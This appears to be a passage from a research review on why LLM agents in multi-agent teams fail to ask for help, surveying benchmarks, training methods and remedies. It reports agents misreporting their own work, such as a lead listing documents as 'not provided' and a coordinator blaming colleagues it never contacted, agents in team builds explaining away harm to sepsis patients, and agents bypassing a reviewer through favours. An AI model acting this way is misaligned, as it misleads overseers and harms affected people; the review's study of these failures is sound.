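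The 26 percent also includes cases where an agent failed to share information, so it does not measure how common such cases are on their own. It corresponds to 13 runs, so chance alone could move it by about 12 points in either direction. The messages also don't show how often agents would write without a reminder, because the prompt tells them to share plans early and requires a final status message.

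Asking many questions is not a sign of good initiative either. Runs that ended in conflicting edits had a higher ratio of questions to plans than runs without conflicts, and Khatua and colleagues interpret the questions as a symptom of trouble. Agents that sent a plan in their first message ran into conflicts 29.4 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for the others. But fewer conflicts did not lead to more finished tasks, and success rates hardly changed when Khatua and colleagues removed the messaging tool.

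Agents can also reply without taking in what their partners wrote. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents work on the same question and see one another's answers over several rounds. A language model labelled the debates, and three people checked a sample of 200. In 94.9 percent of the failed debates, the agents did not recover from a mistake, for example because they ignored a correction or abandoned a correct answer that only a minority supported. The debate format gives every agent a turn, so these records show much more about how agents respond than about whether they would ask.

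### Missing questions and ignored input

The best-known catalogue of such failures, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), seems at first to support the asymmetry. It defines 14 types of failure, three of which concern asking and answering. In the final version of the paper, a language model calibrated against human annotators used these types to label 1,642 transcripts, all from models that are now old.

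| Type of failure | Share of labelled failures | Where the failure lies |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | Asking |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Answering |
| Withholding information | 0.85% | Answering, or not offering help unasked |

Agents failed to ask questions 3.6 times as often as they ignored input. If all the withheld information counts as a failure to answer, the ratio falls to about 2.5. Withholding appears rare in these transcripts, but they cover different systems and tasks from the office experiment, where some models often held back information that colleagues had requested.

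These percentages are shares of all the failures the model labelled, so they do not show how often agents failed when they had the chance to ask or answer. Suppose agents faced 1,000 unclear instructions and failed to ask about 68 of them, and also received 100 pieces of input and ignored 19. Missing questions would then be 3.6 times as common as ignored input, as in the table. But agents would be worse at answering, because they would have ignored 19 percent of the input and failed to ask about only 7 percent of the unclear instructions.

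An agent can ignore input only if it receives some, so the number of such failures depends on how much the agents talk. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which examines when an agent should consult a stronger model, applies the same categories to its own failed runs. On programming tasks, agents often ignored the stronger model's advice when they did not choose when to consult it. On another set of tasks, they ignored advice much less often. A system that sends agents a lot of unrequested advice can therefore look worse at answering than one whose agents rarely talk and so have little input to ignore.

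The labels are also uncertain. Cemri and colleagues report good agreement between their language model and experts, at 0.77 after correction for chance. But in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people using four broader categories derived from the same catalogue reached an agreement of only 0.62 on a failure's main category. The overall shares also changed between versions. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that problems between agents made up 36.9 percent of failures in an earlier version with just over 200 transcripts. In the final version, they made up 32.3 percent.

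### Colleagues in the directory whom nobody contacts

More recent models also fail to ask. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) collected more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent works for a different person or organisation and has documents, tools or permissions that the others lack. It can look up the others in a directory and write to them. Automated tools tagged the transcripts, and people checked the most important tags.

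In the legal tasks, a lead agent prepares a document and can consult specialists who hold some of the source material. Shekkizhar and colleagues varied whether the assignment named the specialists' material. The leads tended to write to the specialists when it did, but often wrote to nobody when it did not, even though the directory listed the specialists and the leads lacked documents they needed.

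The leads' written reasoning suggests more than one reason for not asking. In 46 runs, leads in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, sent no messages and never mentioned the other agents. They may never have considered asking. Some Claude leads considered the specialists but dismissed them, and one wrongly described them as "peer specialists with no role in this deliverable". Naming the missing documents could help in both situations because it shows the lead what is missing and whom to ask.

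Some leads then reported the documents as missing. In an antitrust case, a lead listed an expert report and a sales file among the materials it had not reviewed "because not provided". Two of its three specialists had these files, but the lead had not messaged any of the three. Its document still scored 0.75 out of 1, so the score gave little sign that the lead had failed to ask.

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the lead's poor handling of longer exchanges, not slow or missing replies. But the agents that received requests also made mistakes. One had web access but replied that it had none, because its usual browsing tool had failed and it never tried another way. Some leads asked specialists to analyse documents that only the leads had. Some specialists replied that they didn't have the documents, while others answered from assumptions without saying so.

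Timing makes it harder to tell which agent is at fault when an exchange fails. Leads often submitted their work before a colleague had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. In one run, a lead asked a specialist for an assessment and the specialist answered, but only after the lead had stopped waiting. The specialist was late partly because it had been waiting for another colleague.

Shekkizhar and colleagues present these results as evidence of which failures occur, not how often. They also ran each model in a tool suited to it, so they cannot fully separate the model's effects from the tool's.

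### Counting requests that nobody made

Answers are easier to count than requests because every request gives an agent a chance to answer. In one CollabSim task, agents produce different shapes and have to trade to fill their orders. Chen and colleagues could calculate the share of proposed trades that agents accepted, but the record doesn't show the trades an agent should have proposed and didn't. In the basic set-up, GPT-5.5 accepted 13.6 percent of proposals and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 36.8 percent, though a refusal may be sensible if the price is bad.

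Rules for coding transcripts can make this worse. To find communication errors in CooperBench, Khatua and colleagues had a language model label unanswered questions, vague answers, false claims and repetition. The model had to support each label with at least two exact quotations and leave out doubtful cases. These rules make false alarms less likely, but the model couldn't quote a question that an agent never asked, and it had no label for such omissions. The method is therefore likely to find more failures to answer than failures to ask, regardless of which are more common.

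In their separate classification of failed runs, Khatua and colleagues also require evidence from the conversation. If the only evidence of a problem is in the code or an error message, they count the run as a programming failure. But they counted one run in which the agents exchanged no messages as a failure to communicate a risk. The merged program had crashed because two of its files each needed the other to load first.

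A missing question is harder to notice when the agents talk a lot. In another run, two agents changed the same function in Jinja2, a program that fills in text templates. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. One was adding a setting that should be off by default, but the other's status message listed it as on. Neither agent asked about the discrepancy, and the task failed. Khatua and colleagues could identify the problem because they had a correct solution to compare against. Even then, someone classifying the failure could call it a failure to ask or a failure to use what the partner had written.

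An agent's report can also make its own failure to ask look like a colleague's failure to answer. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a sales task in which a coordinating agent reported that several colleagues, including the marketing agent, "did not issue records" for the case. The coordinating agent had sent four messages during the run, none to the marketing agent.

Careful readers miss failures too. In *MASIF* (2026), a language model searched 1,828 transcripts for failures in the agents' work. Two people then checked 45 of them and found 21 more failures the model had missed. Only five of the 21 were noticed independently by both people. The total includes many kinds of failure, but if readers disagree this much about events in a transcript, their counts of events that didn't happen are probably no more reliable.

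Another problem is that many researchers examine only failed runs. When Pitre and colleagues also analysed 500 successful debates, with the outcome hidden from the language model that labelled them, 91.2 percent contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35 percent, but failures to recover from a mistake appeared in 37 percent of successful debates and 94 percent of failed ones. A similar comparison for questions that agents fail to ask would show whether these omissions hurt the result or are just as common when a team succeeds.

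Researchers can count missing requests if they decide in advance which agent holds what. Shekkizhar and colleagues knew which specialist had each document, so they could tell when the lead never made a needed request. The kitchen's reference trajectories and the office's directory also make missing requests identifiable. Researchers can then compare the share of required requests that were never made with the share of received requests that the partner ignored. This works only in tasks where they know what each agent needs.

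### Agents outside the test environment

Almost all of these transcripts come from tasks that researchers set up. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) comes closer to everyday use by combining published research with failures that people reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss problems with it. According to its classification, 63 percent of the GitHub cases were of types missing from the catalogue by Cemri and colleagues. In a closer look at 50 randomly chosen cases, 39 did not fit that catalogue.

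The catalogue makes finer distinctions between coordination problems, so the poor fit suggests that many reported problems are of other kinds. Agents in everyday use may still often fail to ask, because people report what they notice, and a crash is easier to notice than an agent that carried on without consulting a colleague.

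## Whether training makes models into responders

When a lead agent in the legal tasks wrote to none of its specialists, the transcript did not show why. Researchers most often explain this by saying that training teaches a model to follow the instructions in its prompt, which prepares it to answer a partner's request but not to act on a need nobody has stated.

### How a reward for one reply could discourage questions

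After pretraining, instruction tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good replies, most of which show an assistant doing what a user asked. In preference training, people or another model compare possible replies to the same conversation, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the way raters compare replies puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage. Raters see the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next message. A clarifying question helps only after the user answers it, and raters never see the answer, so they may prefer a complete reply that guesses what the user meant.

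*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the choice of reward determines which reply scores higher. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code at once, but the code also strips out punctuation and common words, which the user did not want. The other first asks about the user's preferences. A judge that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness rated the code higher. Both replies scored zero for solving the task, because the code was wrong and the question contained no solution. The question scored much higher than the code only when the reward took later turns into account.

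If the argument is right, more preference training should make models ask less, and rewarding replies for their later effects should make them ask more. Models should also handle explicit requests better than unspoken needs, whether the partner is a person or another agent.

### Who asks in conversations with people

Most of the evidence comes from chats between a model and a person. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations from each of three collections. For every turn by the expert (the supporter, teacher or persuader), they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the messages. A follow-up question asks for more about something the speaker has understood, while a clarifying question tries to clear up something that may be unclear. The table gives the percentage of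 messages of each kind.

| Conversations | Follow-ups, people | Follow-ups, GPT-3.5 | Clarifying questions, people | Clarifying questions, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 | 10.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Persuasion to donate | 8.2 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues put the model's average shortfall at 77.5 percent when they also counted acknowledgements such as "I see". The model is now outdated, and the gap was uneven. As a teacher, the model asked follow-up questions almost as often as people did.

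*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines real conversations with OpenAI models. Users clarified something in 6 percent of their turns, and the models did so in 2 percent of theirs. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models.

These figures compare people and models in different roles. In a third collection, people played the assistant, and they also clarified in only 2 percent of turns. The threefold gap in clarifying may therefore come more from being the assistant than from being a language model. The gap in follow-ups looks more specific to models, since users asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues warn that the collections contain somewhat different tasks, so neither comparison is exact.

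The models often wrote more instead of asking questions. In 45 percent of their turns, they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5 percent for human assistants. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In one dataset, 12 percent of users' first turns signalled a misunderstanding, but after a turn that did so, 30 percent of users' next turns signalled one too. A reward for a single reply doesn't account for these later problems.

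To compare models on the same prompts, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues built the RIFTS benchmark from 1,740 opening messages by real users. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaved correctly on 96 percent of the prompts that needed no question, but took the right initiative on only 2 percent of the others. The reasoning model o3-mini did no better than the rest. The benchmark may exaggerate the problem, because whether a prompt counts as needing a question depends on how the original user continued the conversation. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as needing one, although many people would be happy with a general answer first.

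*Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes clarifying behaviour as rare in practice, but some recent models seek clarification too often. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which scores how well models decide when to seek clarification, K2-Think V2 had a fairly high success rate but a strongly negative overall score, partly because it took too many turns.

### What preference training changed

Sun and colleagues could not tell which stage of training caused the attention pattern in their two Qwen models. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues had a better way to separate the stages, at least for conversations about emotional support. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first with instruction tuning and then with preference training, and saved ten versions during each stage. For each version, they measured how well the placement of its questions and acknowledgements matched that of human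 supporters.

The match showed no trend during instruction tuning but got worse during preference training. The correlation between the amount of training and the match was −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.78 for clarifying questions. In the preference data, 13.8 percent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which learning to follow instructions itself makes models worse at starting cooperation. It doesn't rule that version out, because the experiment compares more instruction tuning with less, and much of the effect could come early in the tuning.

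The result for preference training is also limited evidence of lost initiative, because the training seems to have reduced the models' agreement with people about when to ask more than it reduced how often they asked. Between the two final Mistral models, follow-ups dropped from 20.0 to 16.0 percent of messages, while clarifying questions rose from 0.5 to 0.9 percent, a change within the margin of error. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues also examined Llama models that other researchers had trained on real human preferences. Depending on the training method, these models used questions and acknowledgements 7 or 12 percent less often after preference training, while their agreement with people fell by about 40 percent.

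### Rewarding a question for what follows it

If raters undervalue questions because they see only one reply, showing them what happens next should help. Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this on short factual questions, many of them ambiguous. Simulated users answered the model's clarifying question, the model gave its final answer, and the preference label depended on whether that answer was the one the user wanted. In a tie, the direct answer was labelled as preferred, to discourage needless questions.

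Across three small models, this method raised F1 by 4 to 5 percent over ordinary labels. F1 combines the share of expected answers a system finds with the share of its own answers that are correct. The comparison tests the single-reply explanation fairly directly because it is between two ways of labelling replies. However, the improvement is modest, and the users were simulated.

CollabLLM extends the idea to whole conversations. A language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times from each candidate reply. The reward for the reply is the average value of these conversations:

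reward for a reply = average of R over the simulated continuations

R = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's rating of the interaction

Here, length is the number of tokens in the conversation, and λ sets how heavily the reward penalizes length. Wu, Galley and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward. The table compares the original model, the original model with a prompt that encourages questions, and the trained version that kept generating new conversations during preference training.

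| Task and measure | Original | With prompt | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: similarity to a target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: solutions that pass the tests (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics: correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

Averaged over the three tasks, CollabLLM did 18.5 percent better than the prompted model in relative terms. In mathematics, for instance, the improvement was four percentage points. A judge also rated CollabLLM 46.3 percent higher for interactivity, but this is less surprising because the training had rewarded a judge's rating of much the same quality.

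On the writing task, Wu, Galley and colleagues also varied how many future turns the reward covered. Rewards covering one to three future turns worked better than rewards for the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward also counted length and engagement. This is good evidence that the reward's horizon matters.

In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 percent. Some participants liked questions about things they had not considered, while others complained about requests for information they had already given.

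None of these measures gives a separate score for initiating. The closest is a test that CollabLLM had not seen in training, with both ambiguous and clear questions about a text.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |

CollabLLM asked for clarification much more often on both ambiguous and clear questions, so part of the change is a lower threshold for asking. GPT-4o asked 3.5 times as often about ambiguous questions as about clear ones. It evidently could partly tell them apart but seldom asked, which fits a high threshold for asking better than a failure to recognize ambiguity.

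### Training with a partner that acts

The user always speaks first in these experiments, so even a good clarifying question is part of a response. In *CollabBench* (2026), Qian, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in games where both partners act. The model played with a simulated partner whose character ranged from energetic leader to anxious doubter. In one game, the partners found household objects and put them in place. The other was a version of Overcooked. The model earned a reward for finishing efficiently, plus smaller rewards at each step for sending a message and for how helpful, responsive and supportive a judge found it.

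Efficiency rose by an average of 19.5 percent across both games and both player positions. In the household game, the number of steps fell from 84.5 to 71.6 in one position and from 90.0 to 63.7 in the other. In the cooking game, scores rose from about 86 to between 99 and 102.

But the gain does not show that the model got better at asking. When Qian and colleagues removed the step-by-step rewards and kept only the efficiency reward, the trained model finished the household game even faster, in 58.4 and 54.6 steps, and its messages fell towards zero. Each message takes up a step in that game, and the model could apparently do well alone.

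This result complicates the argument about single replies. CollabLLM asked more questions because the user held information that the model needed. In the household game, a reward for the final result made the model quieter. Training a model to look further ahead therefore encourages questions only where the benefits of asking outweigh the drawbacks. A model that practises mostly on tasks it can finish alone may learn to keep silent.

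CollabBench doesn't score initiating separately either, but its helpfulness rating includes noticing missing information and proposing plans, and its trustfulness rating includes responding to requests. In the household game, GPT-5.2 scored about 2.7 out of 5 for helpfulness and 3.7 for trustfulness. Qian and colleagues suggest that models probably do better on trustfulness because of instruction-following training. The scoring method could be a simpler explanation. The judge starts at 5 and deducts points for faults, and it checks five criteria for helpfulness but only two for trustfulness, so a model can lose points for helpfulness in more ways. Each rating also covers other behavior. Trustfulness, for example, includes promptly sharing discoveries, which an agent may have to do unasked.

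Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, reward requests between agents directly. Several copies of a model must pick the best option from a table of ratings, and each copy sees only part of the table. For any agent, software can calculate the probability p that the correct option is best, given what that agent knows. The basic value of a request is

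sum over the agents who would learn from the answer of log₂(p after a truthful answer / p before it)

with negative totals counted as zero. If the answer would raise p from 1/4 to 1/2 for two agents, the request is worth two bits. The agent gets credit when it asks, without having to wait for a reply, so a question no longer looks worthless just because it supplies no information itself.

Chen, Lin and colleagues expected useful questions to be rare early in training, so they added demonstrations for moments when a request was the best move. Three small models then improved on all seven collaboration tasks they had not trained on. They also had a higher total score than versions rewarded only for the team's final result. The reported changes in behaviour were that agents shared more private information and more often used what teammates wrote. These changes may explain as much of the improvement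 as better requests do.

### Where the explanation falls short

In a chat, the model is the assistant, but the cook in the divided kitchen directs a partner, more as a user would. The cook's prompt includes an instruction to ask for help, so a model that follows instructions well should try to ask. The cooks did ask, but often for the wrong step. GPT-4.1-mini also opened with a question in the maze, but it was vague. Rewarding models for single replies better explains why they would fail to ask than why they would ask vaguely or for the wrong thing.

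A different account of training fits these failures more closely. According to *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026), models learn in isolation and never experience real interaction among several parties. A model without such practice might well write poor requests even when it asks readily. This account places the cause in pretraining, as Sun and colleagues do. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues also point to evidence that models tend to follow instructions before any instruction tuning, probably because pretraining text contains many examples of it. Later training would then strengthen this existing tendency.

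The success of new training methods does not show which account is right, because a model could improve when taught to ask questions whether earlier training had discouraged them or had just never taught them. The Mistral experiment is stronger evidence because it follows one model through successive stages of training, but it measures only emotional support conversations. A similar test for agents would run the kitchen or office tasks with the same model before and after preference training and measure whether asking declines relative to answering.

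The hardest results to explain are those of models that ask well but withhold answers, such as o3 in the office experiment by Yadav and colleagues. Training models to carry out requests should have produced models that answer readily but ask poorly.

A defender of the explanation could attribute o3's imbalance to its training as a reasoning model, but DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model and showed no such imbalance. o3's training may have rewarded solving whole problems more than pleasing a rater with one reply. This might have taught it to put its own tasks first, which in the office favours asking over answering. The silent player in the household game shows that rewards for results can change how an agent communicates.

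## Whether prompts, assigned roles and repair make agents take the initiative

People who deploy agents usually can't retrain the models, but they can rewrite prompts, assign roles and add software that detects problems. The effect of each remedy is also a clue to why the agents fell short, as it was with the instructions and the sharing bonus that Yadav and colleagues tried in the office.

### Urging agents to ask their neighbours

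In DecArena, Cheng and colleagues spread tools across networks of 10 to 1,000 agents, with an average of about six neighbours per agent. One agent receives a short string of characters and the names of the tools that must transform it. The simplest tasks need one to three tools, and harder ones merge the results and transform them again. Each tool uses a secret key, so a model cannot guess its output. A task succeeds only if the final string is exactly right.

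An agent that receives a request can run its own tool and return the result, forward the request to one or more neighbours, or reject it. Tool names indicate a subject area, which can hint at where to forward a request, but no agent has a directory or a map. An agent between the requester and the owner of a tool has to answer one neighbour by asking another, so the task tests answering and asking together.

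The plain agent decides from what it can currently see. The Collaborative Prompting condition adds instructions to help whenever possible, to forward a request if a neighbour might help, and to reject it only if nobody could contribute. The instructions do not specify which neighbour to choose. Cheng and colleagues designed this condition to distinguish agents that are unwilling to seek help from agents that cannot find a route to it.

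Other conditions supply the route. In one, the first agent learns who owns each tool and the shortest path to that owner. In another, every agent receives the same directions. In a third, software forwards each request to all neighbours. In GraphHarness, a method by Cheng and colleagues, neighbours exchange notes before the test about who can do what, and agents then remember which routes worked. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

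| Condition | Gemma 12B | Gemma 4 26B | Muse Glimmer 30B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 5.0 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Collaborative Prompting | – | – | – | 7.8 |
| First agent knows the routes | 33.3 | 33.5 | 33.6 | – |
| All agents know the routes | 13.1 | 27.7 | 5.1 | – |
| Software asks every neighbour | 56.2 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 40.6 |
| GraphHarness | 28.1 | 30.6 | 38.9 | 53.7 |

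Encouragement raised success by 2.6 percentage points, while telling the first agent where to find the tools raised it by 27 to 31 points. The two gains come from different models, and the paper's main table lists several results under Qwen that its detailed table lists under other models. But even if the 7.8 percent result belongs to another model in the table, encouragement added at most 5.3 points. These agents failed mostly because they didn't know whom to ask, rather than because they were reluctant to ask.

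Encouragement might help more with a model that sends few requests. Cheng and colleagues also score efficiency from 0 to 100, with lower scores for agents that visit too much of the network, ask several neighbours at once or take extra rounds. Plain Qwen agents scored 37.5, which suggests they were already sending many requests. Plain Muse Glimmer agents scored 91.2 but solved almost nothing, so they may have sent hardly any requests.

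Knowing the route was not enough either, since about two thirds of the tasks still failed. Giving the directions to every agent made the results worse. The directions always start from the first agent, so an agent halfway along has to find its own place in them, as the cook did in the recipe. Some agents may have mistaken the first step of the path for their own next step, though Cheng and colleagues do not test this.

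When software asks every neighbour, agents cannot refuse to forward a request or send it in the wrong direction. With both obstacles removed, three of the four models solved more than half the tasks.

Cheng and colleagues trained a very small Qwen model on successful runs and measured the shares of required tools that agents asked for, received results from and used correctly. The average of these three shares was 14.9 percent for the untrained model and 49.5 percent for the trained one, but the proportion of tasks solved fell from 1.5 to 0.4 percent. The comparison is rough because the trained model may have faced a different mix of networks. Still, agents can apparently get much better at reaching the right partners without finishing more tasks.

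### Making one agent responsible for the whole

When agents divide a job, a problem with the finished product may fall outside every agent's part. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at following ethical specifications. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause and tested remedies.

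In one of their tasks, Claude models build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27 of them to reach 95 percent. That would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if it treated nobody else. The builders therefore cannot meet both goals. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program catches.

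One experiment compared a single agent that built a whole program with a team in which a project manager divided the program among eight coders, all running on the same model. The coders could edit any file but could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's safety score was 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and one to five points for two less capable models.

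Srinivasan and colleagues then changed the teams in several ways, running each design about 30 times per model. Some teams had a group chat, and in others agents reviewed each other's work. In some, the prompt made every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In others, the project manager appointed one coder as safety lead to check the complete program, with the authority to change any file. The manager could also write a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work.

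Reviews did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did making everyone responsible. The table shows how many percentage points the more promising changes gained over the ordinary team, averaged across five models. In the second task, the agents build a program that recommends news articles, and the safety score measures how much misinformation it avoids.

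| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The combination was the most reliable remedy. The lead alone raised the sepsis score by 79 points with Mythos Preview but had no effect with Opus 4.1, and its average gain on the news task could be due to chance. A higher safety score also isn't always better overall, since a program that treated everyone would catch every case but at great expense.

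Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. In ordinary teams, an agent noticed harm in 27 percent of runs on average. Teams tested less often than single agents did, and when an agent in a team noticed harm, it was more likely than a single agent to ignore the harm, explain it away or leave the repair to someone else.

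When the analysis accounted for testing, noticing the harm and trying to fix it, the single agent's advantage fell from 24.1 to 3.9 points. Most of that drop came from including attempts to fix the harm in the analysis. Agents can only try to fix harm they have noticed, so this doesn't separate failures to notice from failures to act. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team designs at random but only observed these behaviours, so the results can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On the news task, the behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the gap.

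The safety specification seems to work differently. Its gain in the sepsis task fell only from 15.2 to 14.4 points after accounting for the same behaviours. It probably made the coders' individual decisions more cautious without making them check the whole program more often.

In a team without a safety lead, a coder who suspects a problem elsewhere must decide to go beyond its own assignment. A safety lead is assigned to check the whole program, so it can act by following instructions. The models were evidently able to do the checking, since they did it when it was their job. But appointing a lead does not make an agent better at starting things unprompted, because the initiative comes from the person who wrote the prompt requiring the manager to appoint one.

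A role also gives the agent permission to act, which general encouragement may not clearly do. That could explain why one responsible coder helped more than eight, although the lead's instructions were also more specific. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead with authority over the team raised the proposals' ethics scores above those of a single agent. All these results come from Claude models, and much of what they measure is checking and fixing rather than asking a partner for help.

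### Software that notices the need

Assigning roles determines in advance which agent should look for problems. Software can instead monitor the agents' plans and start a conversation when those plans are about to fail. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to two games. In one, agents gather resources and make tools. To mine coal, two agents, each with a wooden pickaxe, must stand next to it and collect it at the same moment. In the other, agents work together to push blocks, and heavier blocks require more agents.

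Before acting, every agent commits to a plan that names its target. The software groups agents with the same target and estimates the probability p that they will meet each requirement: enough capable agents, the right positions, the right timing and the necessary tools. It predicts a failure if

p < τ

for any requirement, where τ is a threshold set for that requirement. It then opens a temporary channel for the group and states which requirement the plans are likely to violate. The agents discuss the problem and revise their plans, and they can interrupt other agents to bring them in. Afterwards, the software waits for a while before raising the same target again.

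If two agents set out to mine coal and one has no pickaxe, the software detects the problem, chooses when to act and brings the right partners together, so the agents only have to work out a solution. Like o3's opening message in the maze, this replaces much of the work of initiating with responding. Asking agents to write down what a partner probably wants helped the pairs building with blocks, but with that method the agents still have to notice problems themselves.

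Yang and colleagues report that the method improves success and helps teams meet the requirements, but they describe only one run in detail, a game with three GPT-5.4-mini agents. After the first repair, the agents stopped gathering only wood and began making tools. They later reached stone and coal, and their score rose sharply near the end. One run cannot show how much of that rise came from the repair. The software also needs each task's requirements, which are easy to get in a game but often impossible to get in ordinary work.

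### When to speak and when to stay silent

Agents also need to recognize when they should not take the initiative. *ProACT* tests this in conversations between people, where an agent can send the group a short message or say nothing. The method first has a model check for any of eight problems, such as a conflict, a forgotten constraint or a discussion going in circles. If the model finds a problem that seems to need outside help, it follows a short procedure for that problem. Otherwise it stays silent.

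The test set contains 3,244 moments from conversations, three quarters of them real and the rest synthetic. Half are labelled as calling for silence and half as calling for a message. On the moments that called for silence, GPT-5.4 spoke every time when it simply wrote the next message, but only 39.3 percent of the time with ProACT. A smaller model rated GPT-5.4's behaviour on these moments as appropriate 89.6 percent of the time with ProACT, up from 65.2 percent without it. The four other models tested also improved.

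The comparison favors the method, because a model that only writes the next message has little opportunity to choose silence. Comparing how often ProACT spoke when a message was due and when silence was due is more informative. Where a message was due, the judge rejected 16.5 percent of ProACT's silences, and these rejected silences made up 4.7 percent of all such moments. ProACT must therefore have stayed silent at about 28 percent of those moments and spoken at about 72 percent, whereas it spoke at 39 percent of the moments where silence was due. It could partly tell the two apart, but it still interrupted often, according to the labels.

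The labels are also imperfect. The judge accepted most of the silences at points labelled as needing a message, often because people in the conversation were already solving the problem. The test used past conversations, so it cannot show whether a message would have helped the group or how people would have reacted to repeated interruptions.

### What too much initiative costs

Yang and colleagues directly measured the downside of communication among agents. Teams in their resource game had limited real time, so every minute of talking or reconsidering plans left less time to play. Some teams did not communicate, some had a leader who sent instructions, and some had agents speak in a fixed order before acting. The table shows averages over five runs.

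| Team | Communication | Score | Messages | Interruptions | Game steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-5.4 agents | None | 809.0 | 0 | 0 | 99.8 |
| 3 GPT-5.4 agents | Leader | 266.8 | 36.8 | 19.4 | 68.2 |
| 3 GPT-5.4 agents | Fixed order | 181.6 | 26.8 | 22.0 | 54.2 |
| 6 GPT-5.4-mini agents | None | 86.8 | 0 | 0 | 82.2 |
| 6 GPT-5.4-mini agents | Leader | 141.8 | 127.4 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| 6 GPT-5.4-mini agents | Fixed order | 27.4 | 75.2 | 61.2 | 22.6 |

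With a leader, the GPT-5.4 team played about a third fewer steps but lost two thirds of its score. The score may have fallen so far partly because the most valuable resources come late. Wood has a base value of 1 and a diamond 80, so missing the end of the game loses more points than missing the beginning. The messages did improve coordination in that the agents less often tried to collect something without the necessary tools, but this did not make up for the lost time.

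The weaker model's larger team did better with a leader, which would make sense if its agents planned poorly alone. But the scores varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. The rules also required the agents to communicate, and the drawbacks of communicating might be smaller for agents that wrote only when they needed help.

Asking everyone has a similar drawback in DecArena. One part of the efficiency score is 100 divided by the average number of neighbours an agent asks at once, so an agent that always asks six neighbours scores about 17 on that part. When software sent every request to every neighbour, Gemma 4 26B solved 71.3 percent of the tasks instead of 6.4 percent, but its overall efficiency fell from 59.9 to 36.4. Qwen solved more tasks, and did so more efficiently, with the learned routes of GraphHarness than by asking everyone. The other three models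 solved far more tasks by asking everyone, so needless messages can be worth the lost efficiency when agents don't know whom to ask.

Initiative can also cause harm when the partner does what was asked. In the programming tasks by Choudhury and colleagues, agents that asked a file's owner for a favour bypassed the reviewer who was supposed to approve such changes. Telling owners to edit only what their own task required stopped these favours, and the owners still completed all their own tasks. Yet coders in the sepsis teams often failed to stop harm because they kept to their own assignments. An instruction that protects a review process could therefore discourage an agent from reporting or fixing a problem that nobody else has noticed.
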